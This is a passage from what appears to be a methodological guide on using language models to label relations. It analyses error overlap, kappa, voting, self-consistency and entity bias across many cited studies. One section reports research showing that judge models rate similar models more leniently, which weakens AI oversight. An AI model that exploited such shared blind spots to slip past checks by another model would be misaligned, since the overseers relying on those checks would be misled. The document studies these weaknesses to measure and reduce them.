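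Above that minimum, agreement depends on how much the errors overlap. Suppose two labellers each get 80% of a balanced yes/no task right, with errors split equally between the yes items and the no items. Each answers yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two wrong answers to the same yes/no question always match, so agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. If they make the same errors, agreement and kappa are both 1.

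| Overlap of errors | Agreement | Kappa | Share of agreed labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 100% |
| What independence would produce | 0.68 | 0.36 | 94% |
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% |

Both labellers are 80% accurate in every row, but the labels they agree on become less accurate as kappa rises. Keeping only the labels on which two models agree therefore improves accuracy most when kappa is low and not at all when kappa is 1.

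The minimum also assumes that both models label the same items. When each model extracts its own set of relations, high precision does not guarantee overlap. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, four models processed the same 9,978 abstracts with the same prompt, and each extracted whatever relations it found. Experts judged 85% to 100% of each model's relations correct. Yet for each pair of models, only 6% to 11% of their combined relations came from both, and two-thirds to three-quarters of each model's relations came from that model alone. The models mostly reported different facts and did not contradict each other.

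### How often models share a mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

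In a regression on the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the match rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The regression predicts a match rate of 60% for two Helm models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

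Random choice is a weak baseline because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and some models favour a particular position in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) controls for position preference by shuffling each model's own wrong answers among the questions. GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both missed (67%), compared with 31% for the shuffled answers. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Tempting options remain part of the explanation, and they are also a problem in labelling, where "formed on" was the tempting label for Mississippi Power.

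Some shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* mentions a question that all four models answered with D, although the key is B. As models improve, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which could partly explain why the errors of more accurate models match more often. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so a higher match rate among errors need not mean more shared errors in total.

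Shared errors distort any score that uses one model's labels as the reference. When Kim and colleagues used a single strong model's answers to grade other models, models weaker than the grader scored too high, especially if they came from the same developer, because the errors they shared with the grader counted as correct. Stronger models scored too low because they got no credit when they were right and the grader was wrong. Testing a cheap labeller against an expensive one is likely to produce the same distortion.

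### A similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy

Kappa cannot separate shared errors from shared correct answers. In the example above, two labellers with independent errors had a kappa of 0.36 simply because both were fairly accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that subtracts the agreement accuracy alone would produce. It has the same form as kappa:

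CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Both terms use the probabilities that the models assign to the options. To get observed agreement for an item, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, then average over all items. Chance agreement is

p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × m

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). The first product is the chance that two independent models are both right. The rest is the chance that both are wrong and land on the same wrong option.

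If only the labels are available, the chosen label gets a probability of 1. For the two labellers, each 80% accurate, chance agreement is then 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. CAPA is 0 when their errors are independent, 1 when they share every error and −0.25 when they share none. In the same three cases, kappa is 0.36, 1 and 0.20.

CAPA needs reference labels to calculate p₁ and p₂, so a team cannot use it to decide whether to trust two models on unlabelled data. A wrong reference label also raises CAPA, because two models that are both right then appear to share a mistake. The formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, which makes sense for exam questions whose options can be shuffled. In relation data, errors concentrate on a few labels such as "no relation", so the version to use is the separate one that Goel and colleagues provide for classification.

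They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, in line with the Helm results. They also had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct one. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A model that checks another model's labels may also be lenient if the two are similar.

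### Four models wrong on the same 172 items

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) 3,000 yes/no questions about writing systems. Each question paired one of 300 scripts with one of ten features, such as whether the script runs from right to left. The labelling was closed-book, with no source text supplied. The models' accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%. All four were wrong on 172 questions, compared with the five or six or so expected if their errors had been independent.

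On 137 of these items, the models assigned a script a feature that it lacks according to the reference. This error is the closed-book equivalent of over-labelling. In 75 cases the feature was religious use. Fukui suggests that every model learned to associate unfamiliar scripts with religion because the web contains many descriptions of sacred scripts and few of ordinary ones.

Problems with the reference labels weaken this case somewhat. Fukui counts the models as wrong for labelling the Mongolian and Manchu scripts "used for religion" because neither is primarily religious, but that is a stricter condition than the feature states. He accepts that informed people could disagree about this feature. All four models were also marked wrong for answering that demotic, a late Egyptian script, runs from right to left, although that answer is correct. Without the religion items, 97 unanimous errors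 remain, whereas independent errors would produce about five. Bad reference labels would have to account for nearly all of the 97 to remove the excess.

### Three models judging knowledge-graph triples

Similar totals can also be mistaken for agreement between models. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes 38.4 million triples generated from GPT-5.1's stored knowledge. Three models checked a sample against web search results and labelled each triple true, plausible, implausible or false.

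| Judge | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

Hu and colleagues describe the agreement on "true" as high. However, these are each model's overall rates, and two models can each accept about 80% of the triples without accepting the same ones. If all three judged the same sample, Llama and Claude both answered "true" for between 56% and 76% of the triples. They gave the same label to at most about 78%, because Llama never used "plausible". Claude and Gemini could have given the same label to between 60% and 92%.

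The three judges also searched differently, with Llama using fixed queries and Claude and Gemini writing their own. Hu and colleagues conclude that writing one's own queries matters. They are probably right, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the search method from that of the model. When its searches found nothing, Llama may have answered "false" where the other two answered "plausible".

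### Kappa between models of 2025 and 2026

Few studies report kappa between recent frontier models on relation labels. Most published figures come from similar tasks, and they vary widely. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven models sorted 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests by format. Kappa was above 0.9 for every pair, although the models ranged from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to small open models.

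Models agree less when labels require more interpretation. For *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 applied the same codebook to 186 research claims. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.79 for the causal level of the method, 0.52 for the causal level of the claim and 0.61 for the gap between the two. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 for identifying which persuasion strategies a text uses. When eight models judged how far an argument would shift a belief, kappa between pairs was only 0.19 to 0.55. None of these values applies to relation labels.

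Kappas between models become more informative beside kappas with people. *NormasTCU* (2026) compares four people and three models, each model with two prompts, on how relevant Brazilian legal documents are to a search query:

| Pair | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Two sets of model labels | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| A person and a model | mostly 0.41 to 0.60, a few lower |

Here the models agreed well with each other, so a team that saw only the kappas between models would have considered the labels excellent. But the models agreed less well with the people, who also agreed reasonably well among themselves. The most likely explanation is that the models shared a tendency that the people lacked, since models that were simply less noisy than people should agree with a person at least as well as another person does. *NormasTCU* supports this explanation, because the models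 with the smallest bias in their ratings agreed best with the people.

### When a model agrees with itself

A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence that its labels are correct, because a model can repeat its mistakes, as GPT-4 did on REFinD. At a temperature of 0, two runs would match almost perfectly whether or not the labels were correct.

In *Exploring the applicability of Large Language Models to citation context analysis*, Nishikawa and Koshiba (2024) tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on a task close to relation labelling, which was to identify why one scientific paper cites another. The model labelled the purpose of each citation as background, comparison, criticise, evidence or use, and separately labelled the citation as positive, negative or neutral towards the cited paper. It labelled 181 citations twice, with almost the same manual that a researcher and a graduate student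 had used.

| | Two people (kappa) | ChatGPT with itself (kappa) | ChatGPT accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 0.29 | 0.77 | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| Attitude | 0.45 | 0.72 | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Nishikawa and Koshiba conclude that ChatGPT was more consistent than the human annotators but not accurate enough to replace them. However, they measured consistency differently for each, comparing two runs of one model with the labels of two different people. A fairer test would have one person label the same citations twice. The accuracy figures are also uncertain because the reference labels came from one of two annotators who had often disagreed before discussing their answers.

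Choosing the prompt that gave the most consistent labels did not make them accurate. With definitions and a step-by-step procedure in English, ChatGPT's kappa with itself rose to 0.86. It was right on 62% of the citations, but it labelled 148 of the 181 "background" and identified none of the 23 whose purpose was comparison, criticism or use. The published table of its answers implies a kappa of about 0.05 with the reference labels, which is barely better than guessing with the same label frequencies.

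One of ChatGPT's errors involves a passage that criticises the use of mapping technology to suppress political debate and cites earlier work that documented the practice. ChatGPT chose "criticise", but the right label is "background" because the passage criticises the practice, not the cited work. A second run could repeat the error because the passage would still contain the same critical language.

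Newer models label just as consistently. In *NormasTCU*, the kappa between labels produced with two different prompts was 0.91 for GPT-5-mini and 0.82 for DeepSeek 3.2. The models' agreement with people was far lower in nearly every comparison.

Voting over repeated runs corrects occasional errors but makes an error more likely when the model gives the same wrong label in most runs. If a model wrongly answers "formed on" for the Mississippi Power date in 70% of runs, a majority vote over nine independent runs is wrong 90% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) separates this effect from any further dependence between runs, and finds that a stable preference for a wrong label does not explain all of the wrong agreement in frontier models. For ChatGPT's citation labels, a majority vote over eight prompts raised accuracy from 62% to 64%, below the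 70.7% achieved by answering "background" every time.

### Nine models with about two independent votes

Teams often use several models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this by having nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

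The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single model was more accurate than the vote (84.2% compared with 77.7%, and 91.2% compared with 88.7%).

Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

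effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise it above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

Picking models from different developers did not help. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the number of effective votes to 1.9. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike, and the accuracy of their vote fell to 69.2%.

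More elaborate ways of counting votes did little better. Weighting each model by its measured accuracy raised the result to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each labeller's error rates from agreement between labellers, without reference labels, lowered it to 70.7%. Such methods can overestimate the reliability of models that make the same errors.

The items were harder than usual, because Kohli drew a third of them from those people disagreed on most. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes. The comparison with the best model also slightly understates the benefit of voting, since a team needs reference labels to know which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5%, so the vote was 4.5 points better than picking a model at random.

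The nine models all gave the same label on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with 37% of the items on which they split. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous label would have been wrong on about one item in 5,000.

### When a vote helps

A vote can only choose a label that at least one model gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that a vote's accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of items on which every model is wrong. Across 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, β was 5.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, so no vote could exceed 94.8% accuracy. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a β of only about 2%.

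Pairwise figures do not show whether the same errors recur in every pair. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 yes/no items wrong, and each pair shares four errors. If all three pairs share the same four, the ceiling (the share of items that at least one model gets right) is 96%, and a majority vote reaches it. If each pair shares a different four, the ceiling is 100%, but the majority is wrong on 12 items and scores only 88%.

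Real votes can fall just as far short. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and counting votes could not show which dissenting model was correct. A vote of three models also did worse than GPT-4 alone on REFinD.

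Voting works better when the models are about equally accurate and make errors on different items. Chen found that, at matched quality, a mixture of models with weakly correlated errors beat repeated answers from one model. Voting also works better when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different developers were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, where careless errors tend to produce different numbers. They were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions. In one case, all four gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

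Relation labelling resembles that science question more than the mathematics. The list of labels is short, one wrong label is often more plausible than the others, and a codebook may contain a convention that no model would predict. For example, BioRED labels a successful treatment a "negative correlation", and models without the codebook would probably all break this rule. Disagreement between models is still useful for finding ambiguous text or missing rules, but it will not reveal an error that all the models make.

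Asking the models to reconsider does not reveal shared errors either. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three standard tests, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on the hardest test 79% were. Instructing the models to argue against the consensus changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Supplying retrieved documents that contradicted the answer changed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. The added text therefore helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, although at least 73% of the wrong answers stayed the same.

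## Experiments that change what text the labeller sees

A relation label describes what a text says, so the text should matter even more here than it did for the medical questions. Without the source sentence, a model can only give the relation that the two entities usually have, which is the wrong label if the sentence states a different one.

Suppose a team has 1,000 sentences that mention both Bill Gates and Microsoft, and the possible labels are "founder", "visitor" and "no relation". Of these sentences, 300 say that Gates founded the company, 50 say that he visited it, and 650 say neither. In closed-book labelling, the prompt omits the sentence and is identical for all 1,000 items, so a consistent model gives the same label every time. If it answers "founder", it states a true fact but mislabels 700 sentences. Its best possible score is 65%, which it gets by answering "no relation",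 even though that is false for Gates and Microsoft. A model that reads the sentences could label all 1,000 correctly.

Distant supervision fails in the same way. Closed-book labelling is in effect distant supervision that uses the model's memory instead of a database. That memory covers more pairs than a database, but nobody can look up what is in it.

The ideal experiment would have a model label the same pairs with and without their source sentences, then score both sets of labels against the relations those sentences express. Most published comparisons instead supply text found by a search and use reference labels that record what is true in the world. A model that remembers enough facts can do well on such a test without reading the text, so these studies probably understate how much the source sentence matters for relation labels.

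### Labelling with and without text

The closest comparison is in *Inferring Drug–Gene Relationships in Cancer Using Literature-Augmented Large Language Models*, where GPT-4o and five other models judged drug–gene relationships from memory, with retrieved abstracts, and with retrieved sentences. The scores below are AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen true relationship above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

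| | No text | Abstracts | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Gemini | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Without source text, GPT-4o ranked 12% of these true–false pairings in the wrong order. Supplying retrieved sentences reduced this to 6%. Supplying abstracts helped only about half as much, although they contain more information, perhaps because the model had to find the relevant statement in them. With sentences, kappa against the reference was 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Gemini.

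Text did not help every model. Mistral, an open model, did best with no text, and its AUC of 0.91 was higher than GPT-4o's score without text. With abstracts, Mistral's kappa was only 0.35. A team that switches to a cheaper model therefore cannot assume that adding text will improve the labels.

*KGValidator* (Boylan, Mangla and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 150 triples from each of five datasets. About half of the triples were false. The models judged each triple from memory and then with several kinds of retrieved material, and could answer that there was not enough information. The table gives accuracy from memory and with Wikidata entries and web results combined.

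| Dataset | GPT-3.5, memory | GPT-3.5, with text | GPT-4, memory | GPT-4, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeX-S (from Wikidata) | 54% | 91% | 85% | 89% |
| Wiki27K (from Wikidata) | 71% | 81% | 86% | 89% |
| FB15K-237N (from Freebase) | 63% | 82% | 81% | 83% |
| WN18RR (relations between English words) | 58% | 76% | 95% | 94% |
| UMLS (medical concepts) | 50% | 50% | 59% | 57% |

GPT-3.5 accepted almost every triple when it relied on memory. Its precision and recall on CoDeX imply that it accepted nearly nine in ten of the false triples. With text, it accepted about one in seven of them and still recognised 97% of the true ones. GPT-4 had less room to improve, because it already rejected about seven in eight of the false CoDeX triples from memory. In the table, GPT-4's accuracy never changes by more than six triples out of 150.

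The jump from 54% to 91% may partly reflect GPT-3.5 looking up the answer, because CoDeX comes from Wikidata and the Wikidata entry may contain the fact that the model has to judge. On UMLS, a search could find little about triples such as "age group performs social behaviour", and the retrieved text made almost no difference.

Supplying text also made GPT-4 stricter in some conditions. On the Freebase triples, passages from Wikipedia and Wikidata reduced its recall from 72% to 59% and raised its precision from 87% to 90%. Boylan and colleagues count the extra rejections as errors because the triples are true. But if the passages did not mention those facts, a relation labeller should reject them even though they are true.

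Llama 2, an open model from 2023 with 70 billion parameters, labelled nearly every triple "true", with or without text. Its written reasons included relevant facts from the retrieved passages, so it had processed them to some extent, but it still answered "true".

Zhang, Reklos and colleagues (2023) found a similar difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an earlier study, *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)*. They gave the models a subject and a relation from Wikidata and asked for the missing object, so the models completed triples rather than labelling them. Supplying material from Wikipedia and other sites raised F1 from 0.563 to 0.618 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.661 to 0.665 for GPT-4.

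GPT-4's tiny average gain conceals large changes in both directions. These are some of its F1 scores for individual relations:

| Relation | Question only | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Person's number of children | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Person's place of death | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Number of episodes in a series | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| River on which a city lies | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Footballer's position | 0.68 | 0.55 |
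| Person's profession | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The gains are for details that a model is unlikely to remember and a reference page states outright. At least one of the losses reflects the scoring. Wikipedia and Wikidata sometimes use different names for the same football position, so a model that copied Wikipedia faithfully could be marked wrong. The procedure may also have weakened the effect of the text, because the models first answered from memory and then had to compare that answer with the text.

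Two studies from 2026 add results for open models. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) had Mistral-7B judge 500 triples from each of four knowledge graphs, half of them false. It did best when the prompt included similar triples from the same graph, with F1 scores of 0.86, 0.91 and 0.87 on three public graphs, higher than every other method tested. On a private graph built from economic and policy documents, it scored 0.68, while the best other method scored 0.74 and answering "true" every time would score 0.67. Mistral could not have seen the private graph in training, so memorisation may explain much of its success on the public ones. The private graph is also sparse, which leaves fewer helpful triples to retrieve.

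*BLADE* (Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues, 2026) kept the labelling closed-book and removed information from the prompt step by step. Llama 3 rated how plausible each triple was, and the ratings were then used to help train a graph model. The graph model did slightly worse when the prompts lacked descriptions of the entities, and worse still when meaningless tokens replaced the names. Ratings based only on the relation and the rough types of the entities still had some value. A closed-book labeller therefore uses what it remembers about the particular entities and which relations are usual between things of their type, neither of which shows what a given sentence says.

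Adding background to a text the model already sees is a different intervention. In *From Inductive to Deductive*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) asked models to label software requirements with categories such as "loan" or "sensor". Every prompt contained the requirement, and some also described the system it belonged to. Shah and colleagues report much better results with a rich description than with a brief one or none. On requirements for a library system, GPT-4's kappa with the human labels was 0.641 with short prompts and 0.738 with long ones. The long prompts also contained fuller instructions, so the description may account for only part of the difference. Worked examples also raised GPT-4's kappa on the same system, from 0.543 with none to 0.738 with several, not far below the 0.80 between the two human analysts. Prompts without examples did not show which categories the analysts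 had used, so part of the improvement probably came from seeing the category names.

### When the sentence contradicts the model's memory

A model's correct label may be based on the source sentence or on a fact learned in training. To tell which, researchers use sentences that support a different label from the one the learned fact supports.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked for the relation between Gates and Microsoft in that context. Given the options "founder" and "visitor", GPT-3.5 answered "founder", so the label still came from the model's memory rather than the supplied sentence.

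For a larger test, Wang and colleagues used a dataset that other researchers had built from Re-TACRED, a revised version of TACRED. It puts the names of each entity pair into a new sentence that expresses a different relation between entities of the same types. The correct label is the one that fits the new sentence. Wang and colleagues removed all items with "no relation" as either the old or the new label, because a model might also choose that answer when it was unsure.

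They report F1 and the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = old / (old + new)

where "old" is how often the model gives the pair's original relation and "new" is how often it gives the one in the new sentence. If a model gives the original relation for 30 of 100 items, the new one for 60 and something else for ten, the ratio is 30/90, or 33%. The ten other errors do not count. A model can therefore have a ratio of zero and still label badly, so the ratio is useful only beside F1.

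The most direct remedy is to replace names such as "Bill Gates" and "Microsoft" with placeholders, so that the model cannot recall who founded what. When Wang and colleagues did this, the memorisation ratio fell to 0, but F1 was only 37.9. Names also carry information that a labeller needs. A labeller cannot tell "born in city" from "born in country" without knowing what kind of place a placeholder stands for.

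Their solution was to define each placeholder with a group of similar entities:

1. Replace both names in the sentence with placeholders.
2. Ask the model to name two entities similar to each original.
3. State that the first placeholder can be any of Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Steve Jobs, and the second any of Google, Microsoft and Meta.
4. Put these definitions before the sentence and ask for the relation.

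GPT-3.5 then chose "visitor" for the Building 99 sentence, and F1 on the full test was 71.8. The order of the names within each group matters, because when both original names were in the same position, the model could match them up again and the memorisation ratio rose considerably. The groups still worked without the original names, which suggests that the model mainly needed to know what kind of thing each placeholder stood for.

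Rewording the question helped less. One version turned the sentence into a statement by a narrator called Bob and asked for Bob's opinion about the relation. This raised F1 on relations by 0.6 to 4.7 points compared with the plain question. When the prompts had no additional task instructions, the defined placeholders lowered the memorisation ratio by 17.6 points more than the best rewording did.

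A simpler kind of placeholder gives the entity's type. *An extensive benchmark study on biomedical text generation and mining with ChatGPT* used a prompt in which one marker stood for the gene and another for the disease, and asked whether the text indicated a relationship between them. Such markers give the model enough information for many biomedical labels. They would be less adequate for a label list that distinguishes cities from countries, unless the markers did so too.

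Smaller classifiers trained on labelled sentences also depend on names. In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) trained LUKE and RoBERTa and tested both on the original sentences and on copies with new names of the same type, none of which had appeared in training. The figures are micro-F1 scores.

| Dataset | LUKE, original names | LUKE, new names | RoBERTa, original names | RoBERTa, new names |
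|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED (news and web) | 71.1 | 63.8 | 70.8 | 61.5 |
| BioRED (biomedicine) | 56.9 | 51.8 | 57.7 | 47.9 |
| REFinD (finance) | 75.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 72.7 |

The sentences still expressed the same relations, so a classifier that relied only on the wording would have scored just as well. The drop was smallest on REFinD, possibly because company filings often state relations in standard phrases, so classifiers need the names less. Hiding the names altogether was again too drastic, reducing LUKE's score on the original TACRED sentences from 71.1 to 63.6.

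Mensah and colleagues did better by adding noise to the classifier's internal representation of each name, which obscures which entity is named but keeps some of the meaning. With this change, LUKE scored 66.5 on TACRED with new names and 58.7 on BioRED. They acknowledge that the method does not easily extend to large language models. A team that uses a commercial model through an interface cannot alter its internal representations, so it has to change the prompt instead, as Wang and colleagues did.

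Models from 2026 still show entity bias, although the best of them show much less. In the Hebrew study by Keinan and colleagues, the strongest models rarely made mistakes like the one about Brazil and Venezuela. Those errors came up in ordinary passages, and the study did not move pairs into contradictory sentences, so it gives no memorisation ratio to compare with GPT-3.5's. In the medical tests described in the previous section, recent models kept most of their unanimous wrong answers even when given retrieved documents that contradicted them.

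A team can check its labeller for entity bias without reference labels. It replaces the names in a few hundred sentences with others of the same type, labels both versions and reads the items whose labels differ. The replacement does not change the relation the sentence expresses, so at least one of the two labels must be wrong. Some differences will be random, and labelling the original sentences twice shows roughly how many to expect.

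### How much text to supply

A single sentence does not always contain enough evidence. For example, a sentence may say "he founded it in 1975" when the names are in the previous sentence. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), a small trained classifier labelled whether sentences in German climate news presented a threat or a solution. Its F1 was 0.83 when it also saw the preceding sentence and about ten points lower when it did not. This task differs from relation labelling, but references to earlier sentences cause the same difficulty in both.

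More text does not always improve labelling. A language model in the same study saw the whole article and reached an F1 of only 0.78, but it was a different kind of model and had not trained on the data, so the extra text may not explain the low score. The drug–gene results are better evidence, since the same models did worse with abstracts than with sentences.

Irrelevant text can also suggest an answer. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) studies cases in which a model seems to take its answer from an unrelated sentence in the prompt. In one example, the sentence says that Hanoi is a twin city of Bangkok, and the paper lists Vietnamese and Thai as answers it could lead to. A long passage in a labelling prompt contains many such sentences, whose names and facts could influence the label.

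Some relations are not stated in words, however much text the model gets. Nishikawa and Koshiba examined the citations that ChatGPT had labelled wrongly or inconsistently, and found that the surrounding sentences did not explicitly state their relation to the cited paper. They thought people could have inferred the connection fairly easily. Telling the model to judge only by what the text states may make such errors more common. The codebook has to specify how much inference it allows, and the people who set the reference labels have to follow the same rule.

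When a model is given a whole document, the main risk is that it will give an answer that the text does not contain. *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* (Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues, 2025) compares human reviewers with three AI set-ups on 11 questions about each of 33 papers on fisheries run by local communities. The human reviewers found relevant information for 74% of the 363 combinations of paper and question. The AI set-ups were one run of GPT-4 Turbo, three runs merged into one answer, and Elicit, a commercial tool for extracting information from research papers.

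| | Answered, but reviewers found nothing | Not answered, but reviewers found something | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, one run | 15% | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three runs | 19% | 15% | 66% |
| Elicit | 27% | almost 0% | about 73% |

Kappa on whether a paper contained the information was below 0.10 for all three. Elicit answered every question but one, and because the information was usually present, it had the highest raw agreement but a kappa below 0. GPT-4 Turbo left some questions unanswered, but these were often ones the reviewers had answered. Its single run answered more than half of the questions for which the reviewers had found no information, and left unanswered more than a quarter of those for which they had found some.

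The reviewers' judgements are not a perfect reference. Each paper went to only one of the five reviewers, and two of the researchers later re-examined 56 cases that the evaluation team had flagged. In 28, the AI's answer was faithful to the paper, often with details that the reviewer had left out. In 21, the answer was true but too general, and in seven the AI had clearly misread the question. The 56 cases were not a random sample, so they do not show how much of the low kappa is due to the reviewers.

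A document can mislead a labeller even if everything in it is true. In one example, Elicit was asked how a community in the Solomon Islands monitors its fishery. The reviewer found no answer in the paper, but Elicit answered that the community used interviews, historical aerial photographs, satellite images and field surveys. These methods probably all appear in the paper, but they look like the researchers' methods, not the community's. The equivalent error in relation labelling is to find a real relation in the passage and assign it to the wrong pair.

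### "Not stated" as an answer

A grounded prompt needs an answer option for text that does not settle the question. The usual option, "no relation", covers both sentences that express no relation between the pair and sentences that express one missing from the list, as the Mississippi Power sentence does.

Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*, show how common the second situation may be. They gave GPT-4 only items from REFinD and TACRED whose reference label was "no relation", and tested it under three sets of rules. With no list to choose from, GPT-4 proposed a relation in its own words for 77% to 82% of the items. When it had the REFinD list but could add to it, it proposed a new relation for 7% to 10%. When it had to choose from the list, its reasoning sometimes included a better label, such as "shareholder of", but its final answer was "no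 relation". The paper calls this conservative bias because the final label leaves out information that was in the model's reasoning.

The paper concludes that conservative bias is twice as common as hallucination, but its two rates have different denominators. Hallucinations are a share of all items, while conservative bias is a share of the items on which the model fell back on "no relation". The published figures for GPT-4 at the lower temperature allow a conversion to the same basis:

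| | Conservative bias, share of all items | Hallucination, share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| REFinD | 0.66% | 0.04% |
| TACRED | 0.10% | 15.47% |

On this basis, conservative bias was far more common on REFinD and hallucination was far more common on TACRED. These results don't establish a general ratio between the two.

The REFinD hallucination rate of 0.04% can also be reconciled with the 66% to 73% that the 2024 study recorded for GPT-4 on the same kind of item only if the two studies counted different things. In the newer study, GPT-4 answered "no relation" for only 58% of the REFinD items. If most of the others received a relation from the list, those labels were unsupported but not counted as hallucinations. The low rate is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 chose labels from the list, but not a good measure of whether the sentences supported them.

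Separate "not stated" and "other" options would make the labels more useful. "Not stated" would mean that the text expresses no relation between the pair, and "other" would mean that it expresses one outside the list, which the model then describes in a few words. These descriptions show which labels the list lacks, and the "not stated" items become cleaner examples of sentences with no relation. The two labels can still be merged later in the training data.

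A model that is allowed to answer "not enough information" may not use that option well. Llama 2 had the option but almost always answered "true". GPT-4 Turbo could report that a fisheries paper had no relevant information, but did so nearly at random. A team should therefore test the option on sentences that experts have already marked as not stating the pair's relation, including some where the relation is true and well known. For example, a model that labels Gates the founder of Microsoft when the sentence only describes a visit is not using the option correctly.

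### Quoting the supporting words

A stricter prompt requires the model to quote the words that justify its label. For Mississippi Power, the model would have to quote the phrase about being admitted to do business, and anyone who compared that phrase with "formed on" would see the mismatch. For Brazil and Venezuela, the model could quote only words about a football tournament.

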